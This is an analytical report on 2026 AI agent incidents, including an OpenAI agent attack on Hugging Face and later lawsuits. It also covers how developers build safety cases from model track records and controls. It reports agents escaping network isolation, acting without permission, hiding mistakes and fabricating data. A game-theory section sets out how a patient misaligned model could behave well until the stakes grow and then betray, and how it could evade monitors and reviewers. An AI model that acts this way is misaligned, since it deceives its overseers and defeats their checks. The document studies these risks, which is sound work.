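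The investigators also had far too much material for people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the internal model and removed the package service from the research environment. High-risk agents must now run behind two separate layers of network isolation, so a single flaw should no longer be enough to let one out. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

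Reasoning monitors must now cover all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The rule will be hard to follow if false alarms are common, and OpenAI has not said how common they are. An agent can also do a lot in 30 minutes, so the company is working towards automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

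OpenAI is also changing the models' training to reward them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. This addresses the situation that led so many agents to the message board. A simple way to report problems to a person would also help, since some agents noticed wrongdoing but saw nobody they could tell.

### The autumn disclosures

In September, OpenAI introduced a system for publishing cases of misconduct by its models. Hürriyet Daily News reports in *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* that it covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the latest four involved financial, medical and government data, and that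 OpenAI rated two of them as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Such a delay can itself cause harm, because a company can't repair a weakness or warn the people affected until it knows about the incident. Most of the 19 cases happened before the July attack, so they provide little evidence of whether the changes made since are working.

The first six cases, published on 16 September, came from training or testing. Hürriyet Daily News reports that they included attempts to hide mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission. OpenAI said at the time that it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

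In its technical report on the July attack, OpenAI calls persistence valuable but says it can amplify misalignment. Persistence could explain why an agent acts without permission when something blocks it, as happened at Hugging Face, but it doesn't readily explain why an agent would conceal a mistake.

METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without those investigations, companies would have a growing list of cases but little basis for choosing a remedy. An agent that misread an instruction needs clearer permissions, while one that lied about what it did needs closer monitoring and may have to be withdrawn.

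### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. The state also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about the attack and similar incidents. It wants a court to order changes at the company (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

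*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. That is over four times the number of cases OpenAI had published by mid-October, though the two counts may be based on different definitions. If the allegation is true, outsiders who judge OpenAI's models by the published cases see only a small part of the record.

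OpenAI replied that it was working to address misconduct by its models and that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). METR's catalogue and the Mythos 5 incident support the claim that other developers have the problem too. But a problem known across the industry is easier to foresee. OpenAI must also account for its own technical report, which shows that staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May, six weeks before the company restarted the test.

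## How AI developers weigh good conduct against restrictions when they widen access

Before restarting a test or releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether doing so is safe enough. In industries such as nuclear power and rail, regulators often expect an operator to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers have begun to write similar documents. Anthropic writes what it calls risk reports, in which it argues that the risk from a given model is acceptably low.

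A developer can argue, mainly from a model's behavior so far, that the model would not do serious harm. The developer can also argue that the model could not do serious harm, because it lacks the ability or because restrictions and monitoring would stop it. Anthropic's reports use both arguments, and the balance between them has changed quickly as its models have improved.

### Four arguments for safety

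*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, was an early attempt to sort the arguments open to AI developers. It divides them into four kinds:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: the system could not cause a catastrophe given the measures around it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could do substantial harm but behaves well anyway.
- Deference: credible AI advisers say that the system is safe.

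Clymer and colleagues ordered the arguments that an AI system is safe by how powerful the system is, starting with the argument that it is unable to cause harm. A program that can only finish sentences, for example, hardly needs guarding. A developer whose system could do damage if left alone has to rely on controls, or on the system's good behaviour if it might defeat them.

Arguments from trustworthiness rest on a model's track record, and arguments from control rest on its environment. Arguments from inability also depend on a record, because testers establish inability by giving the model hard tasks and watching it fail. If the model fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, the testers will mistake a capable system for a weak one. Arguments from deference rely on an adviser's judgment, so the adviser's own record has to be good enough.

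### Anthropic's 2025 pilot

Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was a practice exercise covering Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had already judged to be below the capability level at which its policy would require such a report. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people at the company.

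Anthropic defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, hide a backdoor in code, corrupt its successors' training data, copy itself out of the company or skew decisions inside a government. Anthropic also made three general claims about Opus 4 that counted against all nine. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives a verdict on each claim.

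| Claim about Opus 4 | Evidence | Rests on | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work | Capability tests, informal early trials and similarity to earlier models | The model's limits | Agreed |
| On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks | Its failure to do so even when prompted to | The model's limits | Mostly agreed |
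| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next | An alignment audit, trials on models with planted faults, and observed use | Track record | Mostly agreed |

None of these claims is about the environment. Anthropic addressed restrictions and monitoring further down, where it listed the factors that would reduce the risk on each route and estimated their strength.

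METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but disagreed with Anthropic mainly about written reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a model with a harmful aim would probably reveal it in its written reasoning, at least on complex tasks. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory act on such an aim by something like instinct, without ever writing it down. Anthropic was therefore perhaps too confident, in METR's view, about the model's conduct and about the monitors that read its reasoning. METR still considered this behavior unlikely, partly because earlier models had not shown it and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. The model's limited capability thus helped support the conclusion when the evidence about its conduct looked weaker, but the same argument could not be made for a much stronger model.

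METR also questioned some of the evidence for those limits. Anthropic had pointed out that users could easily trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules, but METR thought this was barely any evidence about its skill at long tasks. METR also thought that an expensive setup, such as running the model a thousand times and taking a vote, might let it complete hour-long software tasks reliably. Neither point changed METR's conclusion, because hour-long tasks are probably still far short of what serious sabotage requires.

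METR's review improved the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. But METR depended on Anthropic for much of its information, including answers to a checklist of assumptions that it could not publish.

### How the argument changed in 2026

By February 2026 Anthropic had changed the order of its argument. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, it claimed first that any model it trained by its standard methods in the near future was relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and second that its alignment assessment had found no such goals. The model's limits now came third, and Anthropic used them to support that finding, arguing that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to undermine the assessment.

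Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, its newest, mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Model 2 appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives its score on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers as 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic could hardly argue that such a model is safe because it gets lost after half an hour. It made eight claims about misalignment instead:

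| Claim in August 2026 | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed | The models' limits |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Track record |
| Severe misalignment that is pervasive but unknown is very unlikely | Track record: earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way these models were trained, and an alignment assessment |
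| Expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Mostly track record |
| Controls are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Environment: monitoring, sandboxes, code review and automatic blocking |
| Controls are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Environment |
| Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen | Anthropic's judgement |
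| The risk that somebody deliberately engineers a misaligned model is low | Mostly the conduct of people and the company's security |

Anthropic's argument used to cite the models' general unreliability, but it now makes a narrower claim about their limited ability to act unseen. It also relies more on the models' past record, and controls have moved from the details of each route into the main argument. This only partly follows the order in *Safety Cases*, because Anthropic took up control and trustworthiness together instead of one after the other. Bowman had already concluded from the pilot that the usual division into capability, alignment and control was inadequate for current models, which could do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them.

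There is also a trace of deference. The August report contains a review of the misalignment argument by Claude, about two pages long.

Anthropic considers pervasive hidden misalignment unlikely, based on the record of earlier models and on its alignment assessment. These two pieces of evidence overlap, because what Anthropic knows about the good behaviour of earlier models comes largely from similar assessments. If those assessments share a blind spot, both pieces of evidence fail. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

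Anthropic did count bad conduct against its models. Axios reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of the recent hacking incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to increased uncertainty. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents on a failure of operational security and on two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both faults, so the models' record had contained a warning, but Anthropic had still rated the risk "very low".

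The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed but complained that such ratings are ultimately a matter of "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement. That fairly describes any argument that adds up "likely" and "somewhat likely" claims.

METR's sharpest published disagreements concern a different danger, that AI will speed up research faster than anyone can manage. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from this as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that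 those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, the point at which it had promised to take more care.

### When the record and the controls fail together

Anthropic thinks its controls are "likely" to stop a catastrophe caused by a known or occasional fault in a model, but only "somewhat likely" to stop one caused by a pervasive fault that nobody has noticed. A model's good record would be most misleading in the second case.

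Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a fault of this kind, and that every such fault would lead to a catastrophe without controls. If the controls would stop 60% of these catastrophes, the remaining risk is 0.8%. But a model that has hidden a fault from testers is probably also good at hiding it from monitors. If the controls would therefore stop only 20%, the remaining risk doubles to 1.6%. These numbers are invented, but a model that passes the tests is more likely to evade the monitors wherever both look for the same signs, such as suspicious written reasoning. Withholding network access doesn't have this weakness, but OpenAI learned that it has others.

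Developers also need evidence that their controls work. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, described attacks that testers had made on the company's monitoring system. Three days after publication, the company clarified that the testers had attacked one key component, not the whole system.

The controls inside the company matter most here. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from outside use less likely than from internal use, and Axios reports that Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2. An unreleased model can still work inside the company, writing code and running experiments for its developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of agents used this way at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

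### Trust that grows with experience

In its constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight for now, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as its trust in their values and behaviour grows. It says that giving them high-stakes power that people could not take back is a much larger step and calls for extreme caution.

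OpenAI acted in a similar spirit when it restored only limited access to its model for long tasks.

Employers similarly give new staff more freedom as they build a good record, and this works when the concern is ordinary mistakes. If an AI agent has issued 3,000 refunds without an error and later refunds will resemble the earlier ones, a manager could reasonably stop checking each one. Continuing to check them all would ignore useful evidence, and a developer that never widened access could not find out whether its caution was still necessary.

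The approach is much weaker against a model that is willing to wait. In 2025, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would gain little by pretending to be less capable than it was, because people would then use it less and it would have fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR replied that a misaligned model might accept that disadvantage while it waited for a more powerful successor or a better opportunity.

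### An enemy who gives good service

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) presents an economic model of this problem. In it, someone must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain, and can judge only by that person's actions. A friend gives accurate information or useful service, but an enemy may do the same for a while because a good reputation brings larger opportunities later. Sobel also described when an enemy benefits from exploiting that reputation.

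In a simplified version, the enemy gains nothing from honest service, knows what is coming and loses all access after one betrayal. The rule is then to betray when the gain available now exceeds the discounted value of waiting:

betray at step t if g(t) > δ × V(t + 1)

Here g(t) is the gain from betraying now, and V(t + 1) is the most the enemy could get from the next step onwards. The discount δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a gain keeps if it comes one step later. With δ = 0.9, a gain of 100 at the next step is worth 90 now.

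Suppose an organisation trusts a newcomer with stakes of 1, 2, 4 and then 100.

| Round | Gain from betraying now | Value of waiting | What the enemy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 72.9 | Serves honestly |
| 2 | 2 | 81 | Serves honestly |
| 3 | 4 | 90 | Serves honestly |
| 4 | 100 | Nothing, since no round follows | Betrays |

In round 3, the enemy would give up 90 to gain 4, so it serves honestly through that round, as a friend does. Three clean rounds therefore don't change the odds that the newcomer is an enemy.

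Round 1 would expose a very impatient enemy. An enemy with a discount factor below about 0.22 betrays then, because the prize of 100 is too far away to be worth the wait. But any enemy patient enough to get through round 1 also gets through rounds 2 and 3, because the prize is closer by then. The second and third clean rounds therefore add no information about intent, although the organisation may feel surer after each one.

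In the model, promising more trust in return for good conduct also creates a difficulty. If the stake stayed at 4, the enemy would have no reason to wait, because the same gain one round later is worth only 3.6. If it expects a record of good conduct to raise the stake to 100 eventually, it will wait up to 30 rounds. A developer that publishes its plan to widen access therefore gives a patient enemy a reason to behave well until access widens.

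An AI model may discount later gains even if it isn't impatient, because the developer might retrain or replace it first. If there is a 10% chance of this before each step, a gain one step later is worth about 0.9 of the same gain now. Frequent replacement therefore makes waiting less attractive, unless the model would value the gain just as much if its successor obtained it.

Nobody has shown that a deployed model reasons like Sobel's enemy. The serious incidents of 2026 look more like impatience, since Mythos 5 and OpenAI's agents misbehaved as soon as they got stuck, for gains as small as a test score. Past records are much more informative about models like these, provided the tests include situations where they get stuck.

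### Starting small

The usual response to an enemy who is waiting for the right moment is to raise the stakes gradually. *Credibility*, a course outline based on a chapter of Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff's *Thinking Strategically*, lists moving in small steps as one of eight ways to build credibility, and uses contracts for house builders as the example. A homeowner who pays for the foundations, then the walls, then the roof never risks the whole price at once. Other economists, including Joel Watson, have studied how partners who are unsure of each other can start with little at stake and gradually risk more.

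Widening access in small steps limits the loss from each betrayal. The organisation in the example went from a job worth 4 to one worth 100 in a single step. If it divides the last job into 25 pieces worth 4 each, inspects every piece and ends the arrangement after any betrayal, it can lose at most 4. This works only if the job can be divided and the inspection is good. Anthropic makes a related distinction in the August report by assessing reversible threats separately from irreversible ones. A company can undo a bad change to its code if somebody notices in time, but it can't recall a model that has copied itself onto other people's computers.

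Raising the stake gradually can also expose enemies, but only if each step is very small. An enemy with a discount factor of 0.9 will wait whenever the stake grows by more than about 11% per step, so doubling it each time would not expose the enemy. At 10% growth, the enemy would betray immediately, when the stake is only 1. Getting from 1 to 100 would then take about 49 steps, or about 460 against an enemy with a discount factor of 0.99. A developer that releases a new model every couple of months is unlikely to wait that long, and shortening the steps wouldn't help, because the enemy discounts a short delay less.

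Starting small therefore limits damage better than it reveals intent. The protection comes from an access restriction, the cap on what any one action can do, and it ends when the developer lifts that cap to reward a good record.

### What restrictions cost

Developers have reason to weigh a system's record against its restrictions because restrictions have drawbacks, most visibly that they make the system less useful. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests its filters blocked by about 85%, to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. This suggests that Anthropic was willing to answer most of the requests it had been blocking. These filters guard against users, not against the model's own aims, but a restriction on an agent will also block harmless work if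 it cannot distinguish it from harmful work that looks similar.

The price can include safety itself, as when filters meant to stop hackers hindered Hugging Face's investigators in July.

Developers can reduce the burden of restrictions by varying them between users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations that pass a verification programme can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Anthropic thus relaxes the model's environment after screening the customer. Even so, it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of its greater hacking ability, and said in the system card that the filters would continue to block some harmless requests.

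Human approval slows work down. The agent in the earlier example acts once a second and needs approval for one action in a thousand. If each approval takes five minutes, the agent spends nearly a quarter of its time waiting. A company under pressure will be tempted to raise the threshold for requiring approval, approve actions in batches or let the agent carry on in the meantime.

Reviewers may also start to approve by habit. A reviewer who makes about 86 decisions a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, would see a harmful request about once every 116 working days. After half a year in which "approve" was always the right answer, few people would read the next request with full attention. Review would still delay the company's work, and the company might still list it as a safeguard in its risk report. The company could test reviewers' attention by inserting harmful requests and counting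 how many they catch, much as airports test X-ray staff with images of weapons. Without such a test, a long history of approvals that led to no harm is very weak evidence that review works, because a reviewer who never read anything would probably have the same history.

These drawbacks explain why developers are tempted to treat a good record as a reason to remove restrictions. A filter or an approval step annoys people every day, while the harm it might prevent is rare and uncertain. Developers would do better to first remove the restrictions that block a lot of useful work and guard against reversible harm, and to keep those that cause little disruption or guard against irreversible harm.

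### The White House commitments

So far, the developers have mostly decided for themselves how to strike this balance and who may check it. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that deals with both. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and ensure that the models don't hack into systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor should also assess them, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved.

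The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" for the board committee to meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

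All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. How much difference the January standards make will depend on what each company accepts as a minimum.

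The auditors' access will matter more than their appointment, as METR's work for Anthropic shows. For the 2025 pilot, METR saw an unredacted report and internal material and interviewed key employees. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the August 2026 report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but removed nothing. For the November review of automated research, METR again had extensive internal data. Anthropic could remove confidential details, but METR could disclose any removal and whether its findings depended on the removed details. All three would count as outside reviews, but only the first and last gave the reviewers much chance of finding something that Anthropic had not put in its report.

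Auditors with good access could test controls more directly than they can test a model's intentions. For example, they could stage an unauthorised login from inside a sandbox and time how long staff take to shut it down.
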